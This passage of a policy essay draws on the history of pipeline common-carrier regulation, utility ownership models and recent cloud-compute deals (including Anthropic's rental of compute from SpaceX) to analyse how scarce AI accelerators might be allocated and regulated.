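Crude oil pipelines once commonly refused shipments of less than 100,000 barrels, which shut out independent producers because they did not have the tanks to collect that much. Some minimum makes technical sense, because neighbouring batches mix in the pipe, and a 36-inch line can move 1,000 barrels past a given point in 72 seconds. In the 1940s the ICC decided that minimums above 10,000 barrels for crude oil, or 25,000 for refined products, were unreasonable. But regulators applied these limits only to the pipelines involved in those cases, and GAO found 13 others with higher minimums. In the compute market, a three-year minimum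 contract can similarly shut out a start-up that needs 120 GPUs for two months.

High tariffs also hurt outsiders much more than owners. If it costs 20 cents to carry a barrel and the tariff is 50 cents, everyone pays 50 cents, as the law requires. But the owner gets its 30 cents of profit back as a dividend, along with 30 cents for every barrel a competitor ships. The same problem would arise if a regulator told Google to charge its own AI researchers and outside developers the same rent for TPUs. The rent would be a real cost only for the outside developers, because the researchers' payments would stay within Google.

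Shippers also needed storage tanks at both ends of a pipeline, and large shippers or the pipeline's owners usually controlled the tanks. The ICC said it had no authority over terminals. Standard had exploited a similar gap early on by rearranging ownership after the Hepburn Act so that its common-carrier lines ended at places with no market and no equipment except its own. A right to use accelerators could likewise be of little use to a developer if the provider controlled the price and speed of the data storage beside them.

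GAO presented these practices as allegations and did not establish how common they were, but it had firmer evidence of weak regulation. Pipelines filed 14,500 proposed tariffs between fiscal years 1970 and 1977, and 99.6% took effect as proposed. ICC staff mostly checked matters such as whether a carrier had numbered its tariffs consecutively. Of the 110 regulated pipelines, 31 earned over 40% on their owners' equity in 1976, and the largest line for refined products earned 121%. Those returns overstate the industry's profitability, because the owners had borrowed most of the capital. Oil pipelines earned an average of 11.6% a year on all invested capital, including loans, in the early 1970s, not much more than the 10.3% for gas pipelines.

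### The 1941 limit on dividends

The Justice Department tried to stop owners from recovering high tariffs as dividends. In 1940 it sued the major oil companies, arguing that these dividends were illegal rebates on the price of transport. The two sides settled on 23 December 1941 with a consent decree that capped each owner's yearly dividend at its share of 7% of the pipeline's value, as calculated by the ICC. In theory, the cap gave owners less reason to set high tariffs.

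The limit was weak because the pipeline's value included assets bought with borrowed money. GAO gives the example of a $100 million pipeline financed with $90 million of debt and $10 million from its owners. The decree allowed $7 million in dividends, a 70% return on the owners' money. A limit based on their own investment would have allowed $700,000. The government accepted the companies' calculation method until 1957, then went to court to change it. It lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Atlantic Refining Co.* (1959).

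Pipeline companies owed less than $21 million in 1940. By 1976 they owed $7.69 billion, more than three times their equity. The decree was probably not the only cause, but it rewarded borrowing. GAO recommended abolishing it in 1979, while the Justice Department argued that even a high limit was better than none. A court ended the decree in 1982, according to the Energy Bar Association's *Report of The Committee On Oil Pipeline Regulation* (1983). A limit on the profit from rented accelerators would face the same difficulty, because cloud companies also borrow against their chips and lease their buildings, and can change how they finance both.

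### Open access to gas pipelines

The Hepburn Act exempted gas pipelines. Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio secured the exemption while the gas company in Cincinnati, his political base, was trying to finance a pipeline from West Virginia. Congress began to regulate interstate gas pipelines in 1938, when it had better regulatory tools, including standard accounts and licences for new lines. Pipeline companies bought gas from producers and resold it to local distributors, so a distributor could seldom choose its own supplier and pay the pipeline company only for delivery.

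That changed after the pipelines got into financial trouble. Many had signed "take-or-pay" contracts, which obliged them to pay producers for gas even if they could not sell it. By 1986 this exposed them to charges of about $11.7 billion. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had also taken over the regulation of oil pipelines from the ICC in 1977, used the crisis as leverage. Under its Order 436 of 1985, a pipeline could volunteer to carry gas for others without discrimination. In return, it could recover some of its take-or-pay costs through a surcharge on customers. Order 636 of 1992 required pipelines to separate their gas sales from transport and set up a system for customers to resell capacity they had reserved.

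Under a firm contract, a customer pays for a fixed amount of pipeline capacity even if it doesn't use it all. Suppose a city's gas distributor reserves 100 units a day for ten years to cover its winter needs. In summer it needs only 40, so it can sell the use of the other 60 to a power station. The distributor recovers part of its costs, and the power station gets transport without depending on the pipeline company's discretion. FERC's job is then to protect the value of these capacity rights and make sure people can trade them openly.

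Makholm and Olive say the change took about fifteen years of work and litigation. It achieved what the Hepburn Act had not, because pipelines that once dominated the buying and selling of gas ended up owning none of the gas they carried between states. The effect on prices is less certain. Makholm and Olive, who are economic consultants, credit the new system with helping American consumers save half a trillion dollars in six years, but that figure comes from comparing American and European gas prices, which also differ for other reasons, including the American shale gas boom.

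They also argue that common carriage made oil pipelines harder to build. Pipeline operators had to keep space for customers without contracts, so they could not sell all their capacity in the long-term contracts that lenders like. Oil companies put more than 40,000 new tank cars on the railways after 2011, although shipping by rail cost at least twice as much as shipping by modern pipeline. Common carriage was only part of the problem. Federal regulators could not license oil pipelines, so developers had to deal with individual states and landowners. North Dakota's output was also growing very quickly.

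FERC has gradually allowed more contracts on oil pipelines. In 1996 it let the Express pipeline from Canada offer lower rates to customers who signed up for five, ten or fifteen years. From 2006 it developed a policy of letting some new pipelines give contract customers priority when space ran short. *Unfinished Business* (Barr, 2011) identifies the main conditions: priority applied only to new capacity, priority customers seemed to have to pay more than others, and the pipeline had to keep substantial space for customers without contracts. Under FERC's 2012 *Kinder Morgan Pony Express Pipeline LLC* order, contract customers got 90% of the capacity and paid an extra cent a barrel to avoid cuts. Barr, a lawyer who has represented pipelines before FERC, thinks such conditions could hold back construction. Demand for the contracts was still strong, and FERC received 74 petitions of this kind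 between 2011 and 2015.

Cloud providers typically offer a discount and guaranteed capacity in the same long-term contract. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission refused a similar arrangement in 2008, when an Enbridge company wanted to charge customers with firm contracts less and exempt their volumes from all cuts. New customers would have had no access to 90% of the pipeline's capacity.

### Dividing 10,000 accelerators

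Suppose an operator runs a cluster of 10,000 accelerators as a common carrier. Developer A asks for 8,000, B for 5,000, C for 3,000 and D for 4,000. The requests total 20,000, so equal prorationing, the traditional method on oil pipelines, gives each developer half of what it requested.

If A doubles its request to 16,000, the total rises to 28,000 and everyone gets about 36% of what they asked for. A's allocation rises from 4,000 to about 5,700, which is still less than it can use. B, C and D each lose more than a quarter of their accelerators because they asked only for what they needed. If they double their requests as well, everyone again gets half of what they need, but the operator no longer knows what anyone needs.

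Something like this happened on the Platte pipeline, which carries crude oil from Wyoming to Illinois. In about six months, requests for its eastern section rose from 135,000 barrels a day to 296,000, according to FERC's *Suncor Energy Marketing, Inc. v. Platte Pipe Line Company* (2010). Some of the increase was real, since more Canadian and American oil was available, but Platte also blamed "gamesmanship". The mismatch was far more extreme on a pipeline system in North Dakota. In April 2011, 196 companies asked it to carry a total of 32.6 million barrels a day, when it had room for 185,000. Barr explains that new customers were inflating their requests to get a larger share. The operator proposed a lottery because new customers' allocations were at risk of falling below the smallest shipment the pipeline would accept.

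**Past use.** Platte responded by allocating space on the eastern section according to what each company had shipped over the previous six months. A company cannot change its record by asking for more space, but it can build up its record by shipping more than it needs. A developer could do the same by running pointless jobs. FERC therefore has to decide when the counting starts. It objected to Platte's original plan because the plan counted shipments from before the rule existed, when customers did not know that those shipments would affect their allocations.

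The greater drawback of allocating capacity by past use is that it protects the earliest customers. Some pipelines even let customers transfer their history to one another. FERC notes that shippers can do this on the Colonial pipeline, which uses a rolling twelve-month average. Platte complained that its established customers were profiting from reselling their allocations, but FERC did not consider that a reason to change the method. Those customers had gained valuable allocations without signing long-term contracts to pay for them.

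**A share for newcomers.** FERC requires oil pipelines that allocate space by past use to reserve some for new customers, increasingly at least 10%. On the Platte pipeline, no newcomer could have more than 3% of the total space, and whatever newcomers left unused went back to the established customers. A newcomer could join the established group after shipping in five of six months. Platte had also wanted to require a month without cuts on the pipeline, but FERC recognized that this might never happen, which would have kept newcomers out of the group permanently.

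Suppose A, B and C used 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 accelerators last year, and D is new. Under Platte's rules, D gets only 300, and the others split the remaining 9,700 in proportion to their past use.

| Developer | Real need | Equal prorationing | After A doubles its request | Past use, with Platte's newcomer rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 4,000 | 5,714 | 4,850 |
| B | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,786 | 2,910 |
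| C | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,071 | 1,940 |
| D | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,429 | 300 |

Even without the 3% limit, D would get only the newcomers' whole share of 1,000, a quarter of what it needs. A 10% share is enough for small experiments, but not for a new company to train a model that can compete with A's. An operator that wanted to help such companies would have to reserve more, or give the whole share to one newcomer at a time.

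**Deposits and penalties.** Platte already had a "ship-or-pay" rule, set at 95%, but considered the penalty too small to work. The example suggests why a charge for unused capacity may fail. A asked for 16,000 accelerators and received 5,700, all of which it can use, so it never pays the penalty. It would have to pay a fee based on the number requested. At $2.74 an hour, renting one H100 for a year costs about $24,000. If every applicant paid a non-refundable 10% of the rent on its full request, A's exaggeration would cost it another $19.2 million, or about $11,200 on top of the rent for each extra accelerator it received.

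A rich developer might still pay the fee in a shortage, and honest applicants would pay it for machines they never received. A refundable deposit would be gentler on them, but A would lose only the interest. The operator could also ask for evidence. Platte could require a customer to show through a third party that it had the oil and could take it away at the other end. A cloud provider could ask whether a developer has its data and software ready. The operator of another pipeline, in North Dakota, penalised customers who booked space and did not use it. They had to pay for the space the first time and paid a penalty the second time. The third time, the operator refused their requests for a month.

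An operator could also set the same maximum for everyone, here 2,500 accelerators, and redistribute any that a developer did not want. A would then gain nothing by asking for more. But A could apply through several subsidiaries, a tactic FERC tried to limit on Platte, so the operator would have to identify each applicant's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership.

**Firm contracts with resale.** The operator could instead sell 9,000 accelerators under long contracts and keep 1,000 for everyone else. It would need a way to choose between bidders. FERC has allowed a Shell pipeline to rank requests by net present value, the value today of all the payments a customer promises. This favours long commitments. If A offers to rent for three years and D for three months at the same hourly price, A's offer is worth almost twelve times as much per accelerator, so A would probably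 get all 8,000.

Resale gives D another way to get machines. When A finishes a training run, it can rent part of its share to D for three months and reduce its own costs. A may prefer to leave the machines idle if D is a competitor, so the contract should let the operator rent out whatever A neither uses nor resells. Firm contracts with this condition seem the best of these remedies for large training runs. They discourage A from exaggerating its needs, because it must pay for everything it reserves, and they help the operator borrow to build more. They work badly for companies that cannot commit for years, which still need the reserved 1,000.

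### How far a cluster resembles a pipeline

A refinery that receives half its pipeline allocation usually gets about half the value, because it can process the oil that arrives and buy the rest elsewhere. A developer that receives half a training cluster may get far less than half the value, because the run takes about twice as long and the model may come out after a competitor's. Prorationing suits inference better, since half the accelerators can serve roughly half the users, provided there are enough to hold the model.

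For training, taking turns often makes more sense. Suppose each of the four developers needs its full request for three months, and the work speeds up in proportion to the number of accelerators. Under equal prorationing, all four would finish after six months. Instead, the operator could give B and D their full requests for the first three months and give C the remaining 1,000 accelerators. For the next three months, A would get its 8,000 and C would get 2,000. B and D would finish three months earlier than under prorationing, and A and C would finish no later. The operator would still have to decide who goes first, which could matter a great deal to A.

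Chips also age much faster than pipelines. Two large pipelines that the government built in the Second World War to avoid German submarines were still carrying gas in 2016. An H100 from 2022 is already two generations behind Nvidia's newest designs, although the shortage raised its rental price in 2026. A fifteen-year contract like those on Express would be far too long for accelerators, and even a three-year contract can cover much of the time a chip is competitive. A newcomers' share should therefore apply to each new generation. Otherwise established customers could take the new machines and leave the old ones to everyone else.

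Adding accelerators is usually easier than building another pipeline. A new pipeline needs a continuous route across land that belongs to many people, while a data centre needs one site with enough power. Pipelines also become much cheaper per barrel as they get larger. GAO calculated that a 36-inch line costs about three and a half times as much to build as a 12-inch line but carries 17 times as much oil. One large pipeline can therefore often serve a market more cheaply than two smaller ones, which makes it a natural monopoly. Doubling the number of accelerators comes much closer to doubling the cost, so several competing cloud providers can survive.

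Expansion still takes time, and every operator depends on the same few chipmakers. FERC acknowledged that more capacity would probably have solved Platte's problem better than any allocation rule, but it had no power to order an expansion. A cloud regulator that lacked this power would likewise have to decide who should go without during a shortage.

### Treating the cloud as a public utility

*Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) proposes much broader regulation, in which American states would put cloud providers under the public utility commissions that already oversee services such as electricity. The commissions would require transparent prices, equal treatment of customers and compatibility between clouds. Nie and colleagues object that the three largest providers give large discounts to favoured customers and to AI developers they partner with.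 They also consider computing power well suited to utility regulation because a provider can meter it and offer everyone the same service.

The case that the cloud is like a utility is reasonable for ordinary storage and processing, where customers rarely change supplier, but weaker for accelerators. Nie and colleagues cite the high cost of a data centre as evidence, but an expensive facility is not necessarily a natural monopoly, and newer companies such as CoreWeave have entered the market. The service is also less uniform than electricity, since a cluster's performance depends on more than its number of chips.

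Standard Oil exploited gaps between state laws. New York and Pennsylvania required its pipelines to be common carriers, but New Jersey and Maryland did not require this of the connecting lines. A cloud provider could move accelerators, or its customers' work, to another state far more easily than Standard could move a pipeline. A national regulator would have a better chance, but the ICC's record shows that it would also need staff who understand the industry. Even experienced regulators find allocation difficult. The Platte pipeline needed new rules in 2006 and again in 2010, and FERC closed an inquiry into how oil pipelines should allocate space in unusual conditions only in December 2024.

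Equal prices could have drawbacks too. A strict rule might forbid the free credits and discounts that start-ups now receive. FERC's approach to Express could avoid this, because it allows different prices for customers who make different commitments, as long as everyone had a fair chance to sign up. Published prices may also help competitors avoid undercutting one another. Nie and colleagues credit railway regulation with ending secret deals, while Makholm and Olive cite economists who found that it did more to help railways form cartels, though both could be true.

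Nie and colleagues leave open how a commission would divide accelerators in a shortage. Full common carriage, a strict duty to serve everyone equally, would make it hard for a provider to promise a developer 8,000 accelerators for three years. Lenders often want such promises before they finance a data centre, so the duty could hold back construction and prolong the shortage. A more modest rule would leave firm contracts in place but require providers to publish standard terms, allow resale and keep part of each new cluster for newcomers. It should also require separate accounts for the provider's own AI teams, because charging them the same price as other customers only moves money within the company.

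Providers would have little reason to accept even that voluntarily. Gas pipelines accepted open access in the 1980s partly because they needed FERC's help with billions of dollars of bad contracts. Cloud companies in 2026 have more customers than they can serve. A government would have more influence over them when they need something from it, such as a power connection, a building permit or public money.

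## Choosing who owns and who runs a shared facility

A company that competes with its own customers always has a reason to favour itself, however good the access rules are. A government can try to remove that reason by changing who owns or runs the facility. The choice also determines who pays to expand it.

| Structure | Who sets priorities | Who pays for expansion | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
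| Owner that competes with its customers | The owner | The owner, from profits and loans | It favours its own business |
| Joint ownership by users | Members, by vote | Members, often in proportion to use | They exclude rivals or cannot agree to expand |
| Independent operator | The operator, under published rules | The owners, who recover the cost from users | Expansion is slow |
| Public ownership | Officials | Taxpayers, then users through fees | Capacity depends on politics and budgets |

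Most AI compute belongs to companies that compete with at least some of their customers. Other ownership structures have a longer history in satellites, electricity and nuclear fuel.

### Satellites owned by their users

A group of countries led by the United States founded INTELSAT in 1964 to own communications satellites jointly. Most members invested through their national telephone monopolies, but the United States invested through Comsat, a private company Congress created for the purpose. INTELSAT's first satellite, launched in 1965, could carry 240 telephone calls at once, and its 1971 satellites could carry about 4,000.

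Under the permanent rules that took effect in 1973, each member's share of the investment matched its share of the traffic. A country with 5% of the traffic paid for 5% of each new satellite and had about 5% of the votes on the board. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes.

Suppose four developers own a cluster of 10,000 accelerators on similar terms. A uses 5,000, B 2,500, C 1,500 and D 1,000. For a $400 million expansion, A would pay $200 million, B $100 million, C $60 million and D $40 million. The cap reduces A's vote from 50% to 40%, but if major decisions need a two-thirds majority, A can still block the expansion alone. INTELSAT avoided such vetoes by letting all but three of its governors carry a decision whatever their share of the votes, but that only works in an organisation with many members.

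INTELSAT financed expansion well but did not tolerate competition easily. Its members had to consult it before using a separate international satellite system, partly to protect INTELSAT from significant economic harm. A company that wanted satellite capacity usually had to buy it from the INTELSAT member in its own country. The telephone companies that jointly owned undersea cables had similar power over outsiders. President Reagan decided in 1984 that the United States needed competing satellite systems, and PanAmSat launched the first private international one in 1988. INTELSAT became a private company in 2001.

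Opening ownership to every user on equal terms, as the Supreme Court ordered in *Terminal Railroad*, would deal with exclusion but would not settle disagreements over expansion. AI developers planning a joint cluster would also have to tell each other how much compute they expected to need and when, which would reveal a good deal about their next models. Joint ownership does not necessarily make a facility open. The data-centre venture Stargate had Oracle and OpenAI among its investors but was to serve only OpenAI, as Ramzanali (2025) notes in *How to Regulate the Cloud*.

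### Independent operators of electricity grids

When FERC opened transmission lines to all users in 1996, utilities still ran most of the lines and owned power stations. A utility could delay a competitor's request or overstate the technical problems, and this was hard to prove. FERC therefore encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to independent system operators.

PJM, for example, runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, but utilities own the lines. PJM collects offers from power stations, works out the cheapest combination that the lines can carry safely, and tells each station how much to produce. It is not allowed to have a financial interest in the companies that trade on its market. In a data centre, a comparable operator would control the job scheduler and the waiting list but own none of the chips.

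Grids run by independent operators have still been slow to expand. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted nearly 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage waiting to connect to US grids at the end of 2023, about twice the combined capacity of all existing American power stations. Many of those projects were speculative, but the typical project that began operating that year had still waited about five years. Grid operators have no power stations of their own to protect from competition, but they also gain little from building faster. Utilities pay for new lines and recover the money from customers, who often disagree about which of them benefit. Data centres have added to the demand for connections, and in June 2026 FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users of electricity, according to IBTimes UK's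 *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

An EU law of 2009 gave governments three ways to separate electricity grids from companies that also generated or sold power:

- **Ownership unbundling:** the same company may not control both a grid and a generation or supply business, so it has to give up one of them.
- **Independent system operator:** the power company keeps the grid, but an independent company runs it and plans new lines. The owner must pay for those lines or agree to let someone else do so.
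- **Independent transmission operator:** the power company keeps both ownership and operation, but in a subsidiary with its own staff, offices and computer systems. Most of the subsidiary's senior managers cannot have worked for the rest of the group in the previous three years. The regulator can force it to make investments it has planned but not carried out.

Ownership unbundling would make Alphabet, Google's parent company, sell either the cloud business or the Gemini models. With an independent system operator, Alphabet would keep the accelerators, but outsiders would divide them between the Gemini team and other developers and could ask Alphabet to pay for more. With an independent transmission operator, Google Cloud would remain a subsidiary, and its managers would make those decisions under a regulator's supervision. The subsidiary's profits would still go to Alphabet, so this model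 depends most on supervision of the three.

A sale removes the conflict of interest, but the new owner has to raise its own money. The German power company E.ON agreed to sell its high-voltage grid to settle an EU antitrust case, and the Dutch state-owned company TenneT bought it in 2010. TenneT then had to build expensive lines for wind power, and in 2025 it agreed to sell 46% of its German business to outside investors to help pay for them.

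### Public ownership of nuclear fuel

The US government took ownership of the country's fissionable material in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors, but "special nuclear material", which includes plutonium and enriched uranium, remained government property. The Atomic Energy Commission leased it to reactor operators, so the government financed the fuel for a growing private industry.

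Congress ended this arrangement with the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964. The Act first allowed companies to own the material, then required power companies to buy their fuel, and the last leases ended by mid-1973. The government still controlled who could have the material, because companies needed a licence to possess it and had to account for it.

The government also remained the only American supplier of uranium enrichment, and demand eventually outgrew its plants. In 1974 the Commission stopped accepting new orders because it had committed all its capacity. President Ford wanted private companies to build the next plant, but Congress did not pass his plan. Foreign customers increasingly turned to new European suppliers. A government that supplied most of a country's accelerators could also fall behind demand while politicians argued over who should pay for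 more.

Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Atomic Energy Community, a public body, still owns special fissile material for civilian use, including that in nuclear fuel. Its ownership changes little day to day, because whoever lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it.

The Euratom Supply Agency has more practical power. It has the first right to buy nuclear materials produced in member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. In practice, buyers and sellers negotiate directly and submit their contract to the agency, which can refuse it or add conditions. In the 1990s a German reactor operator, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, wanted to buy uranium through a British company. The agency would not let the operator use uranium from the former Soviet Union because it wanted to limit European dependence on uranium from there. The EU courts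 upheld the decision.

A government mainly concerned about who gets accelerators could require a license to possess them or approval for large contracts, without buying any itself. Buying them makes more sense when the government wants to support work that commercial owners would turn away. Officials then also have to choose the users and fund replacements every few years.

### Cloud companies that invest in their customers

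The largest cloud providers sell computing capacity to AI developers, compete with them and own parts of some of them. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had used its legal powers to demand information from all five companies.

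FTC staff found that the cloud providers had received significant equity or revenue-sharing rights, and in some cases rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to be an exclusive supplier. Ramzanali gives 2025 figures of nearly $14 billion for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, $8 billion for Amazon's in Anthropic, and $2 billion or more for Google's in Anthropic. The terms have since changed. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, leaving Microsoft with about 27% of the company.

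The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. Suppose a provider invests $4 billion and the developer agrees to spend $3 billion of it on the provider's cloud. The provider gets a $4 billion stake and receives three-quarters of the money back as sales. Other cloud providers cannot compete for those orders, even if they would charge less.

The partnerships could also give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that other companies lacked. A provider can plan its own models using what it knows about how much compute a developer has ordered, what the compute is for and how well the developer's products are selling. FTC staff raised these as possible harms to competition but did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

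Ramzanali also cites a case from the FTC's study in which a provider put a large AI partner's need for scarce chips ahead of a start-up's. This is more direct evidence of favouritism than the contracts are, but the provider favoured another customer, not its own research team. Separating a cloud provider from its in-house models would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved if the provider could still own shares in its customers.

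### Why Anthropic rented from SpaceX

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out that Google and Amazon are at once Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. Anthropic still ran short of compute in early 2026 and rented some from Elon Musk, who had publicly criticised the company.

Demand had grown much faster than Anthropic could add machines. Its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The Hindustan Times article attributes the shortage to the unexpected success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

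Much of the capacity Anthropic had ordered from its partners was for later years. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the company's filings, shows committed long-term spending of $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. These figures exclude some leases that had not yet begun.

Anthropic's partners were probably short of machines too. Google reportedly pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for compute, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Google is the world's largest owner of AI compute, so it would be unlikely to spend that much if it had plenty to spare.

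Competition between Anthropic and its suppliers may have made matters worse. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that cloud providers could favour their own AI products when allocating computing capacity. No public evidence shows that Amazon or Google did so in this case, but outsiders cannot check how either company divided its machines.

SpaceX had spare capacity because it had moved its own training to Colossus 2, a newer data centre. Its AI models had also attracted less interest than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it had many chips and comparatively few users. It told investors that the Anthropic deal was a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", as quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

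SpaceX published the original terms in May 2026, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments would total nearly $45 billion over three years (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). It would let SpaceX take the machines back fairly quickly if it needed them for its own models.

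The companies had greatly enlarged the deal by 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its own listing. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, paying about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, which it expected in December 2026. These figures come from the filing as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The table adds the minimum payments to cloud providers from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), which draws on an amended filing.

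| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Can Anthropic avoid paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | No, it owes this even if it does not use the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, by April 2036 | No, it owes this even if it does not use the capacity |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | No, it owes this even if it does not use the capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

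The SpaceX total is a maximum, so comparing it directly with the minimum payments to the cloud providers is misleading. Either party can give notice on one of the two SpaceX agreements from January 2027 and on the other from March, so Anthropic could lose the first group of machines by early April and the rest by the end of May.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in a single quarter on short-term compute, which they describe as more expensive than long-term capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX received 34.5% of its revenue, about $5.0 billion, from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If both figures are for the same quarter, SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of Anthropic's short-term compute.

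SpaceX's decision shows that an owner may gladly supply a competitor when its machines would otherwise be idle. Anthropic has since begun a programme called Anthropic Direct to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Partners will provide the land and power and run the data centres day to day, and Anthropic will lease the capacity. Payments under a five-year lease come to $125.2 billion before interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. But the same article lists Google ($20 billion) and Amazon ($15 billion) among the companies that could help finance Anthropic's infrastructure, so Anthropic may still need their money to depend less on their clouds.

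### Nvidia's chip allocations and SchedMD

During a chip shortage, Nvidia influences who gets compute even in data centres it does not run, because it decides how many chips each buyer receives. The US Justice Department has been investigating its business conduct for years. NDTV, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that officials have asked whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Groq is a chip start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed in 2025.

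Suppose a cloud provider needs 10,000 Nvidia accelerators, and Nvidia offers 6,000, or all 10,000 if the provider also buys Nvidia's network switches. The provider would probably agree, even if another company's switches were cheaper or better, because the extra accelerators are worth far more to it. Nvidia could then use its strength in accelerators to take sales from other switch makers. It might also have a legitimate reason to link the products, since it designs its chips and networks to work together.

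Officials have also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which develops the Slurm job scheduler. Slurm is used on supercomputers, including some that do national-security work. Because Slurm is open-source, Nvidia cannot stop existing users from running it, and each facility still sets its own priorities. But SchedMD employs many of the people who know the software best. Nvidia could have them add new features for its own chips first, which would make a competitor's chips less attractive to supercomputing centres. Nvidia has promised to keep the software open and continue supporting it.

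The department has also looked at Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, and has asked about Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face. It has not found any wrongdoing, and the inquiry may end without a lawsuit.

### The Vanderbilt proposal to separate clouds from AI models

Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, has drafted a federal law to regulate cloud providers. It would forbid a company from owning both a cloud and the AI models, applications or finished software products that depend on it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could comply by selling their clouds. If Amazon sold its cloud business, AWS, the two companies could not share staff or board members, which would make it harder to pass customer information between them. An agency would decide the details for particular products,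 but companies would have to separate their businesses without waiting for those decisions.

Separation would work alongside neutrality rules. Providers could not discriminate between customers in similar situations or give scarce machines to preferred customers first, and they would have to publish how they set priorities. Ramzanali would also ban discounts for customers who promise to spend a certain amount, because such discounts make it costly to leave. This ban is stricter than the policy that let the Express pipeline charge less to shippers who signed long contracts, and it could make long contracts less attractive to customers.

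Congress has separated related businesses before, as when it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced. The clearest parallel is the break-up of AT&T, which settled a government antitrust case. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone networks and kept its long-distance business. The new local companies had no long-distance business to protect from competitors such as MCI, and AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to about 55% in ten years. Other regulations also helped AT&T's competitors, but the change in ownership removed the local networks' main reason to obstruct them.

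The cloud proposal is harder to apply because it exempts private clouds, where a company uses its own machines for its own work. Meta could therefore keep both its data centres and its models. Google might argue that the accelerators it uses for Gemini are private too, and sell only those it rents to others. Outside developers would then have an independent supplier, but perhaps a smaller one with fewer of the best chips. Ramzanali sets no minimum size for the companies covered, so SpaceX, which trains Grok and rents machines to Anthropic, would apparently have to give up one of those businesses. If it simply stopped renting, Anthropic would lose the supplier that eased its shortage.

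### Would separation slow down building?

The main objection is that integrated companies can afford to build data centres that an independent cloud could not. Ramzanali partly agrees, noting that the parent companies have "deep pockets" and that their other businesses act as anchor tenants, meaning large, reliable customers that help a new facility grow.

SpaceX's AI business, for example, brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from renting out compute, but accounted for $16.4 billion of capital spending (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). Satellite internet had been the company's main source of money. A separate cloud company with the same revenue would have had to borrow or raise far more from investors to build as much.

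AWS would be in a much stronger position. Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, a shorter case for the same reforms published in Issues in Science and Technology, says AWS earns 66% of Amazon's profits. An independent AWS could spend those profits on data centres instead of helping to fund Amazon's shops and film studio. Ramzanali adds that it might attract customers who dislike buying from a competitor, and that investors might value the two companies more highly if they were separate. The higher valuation is speculative, but the profit figure weakens the claim that AWS needs Amazon's money.

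Independent companies can also borrow against long contracts with their customers, as many neoclouds do, but those contracts may not be firm. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's planned compute arrangements are conditional or can be terminated, often because a supplier still needs financing, facilities or approvals. Anthropic expected to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Many independent suppliers also rely on the large companies they are supposed to compete with. For example, Nvidia is an investor in CoreWeave, and Microsoft and Google are among its customers.

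The risk that separation would slow construction is real for SpaceX, small for AWS and in between for Google. An immediate sale of all three big clouds would also be disruptive while they are adding capacity as fast as they can. A milder first step would be to copy the EU's independent transmission operator model. A provider would keep its data centres, but a separate office with its own managers would divide machines between the provider's researchers and its customers, and a regulator could inspect the office's records. The rules should also cover developers in which the provider owns a stake, because the FTC's evidence concerned a favoured partner. If the records showed that the provider still put its own models or partners first, Congress would have much better grounds for ordering a sale.

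## Allocating publicly funded computing time

Researchers can usually use government-funded computers for free, so time on them cannot be allocated by price. Observatories and national supercomputing centres have dealt with this problem for decades, and public AI programmes have adopted many of their methods.

### How telescopes and supercomputers share time

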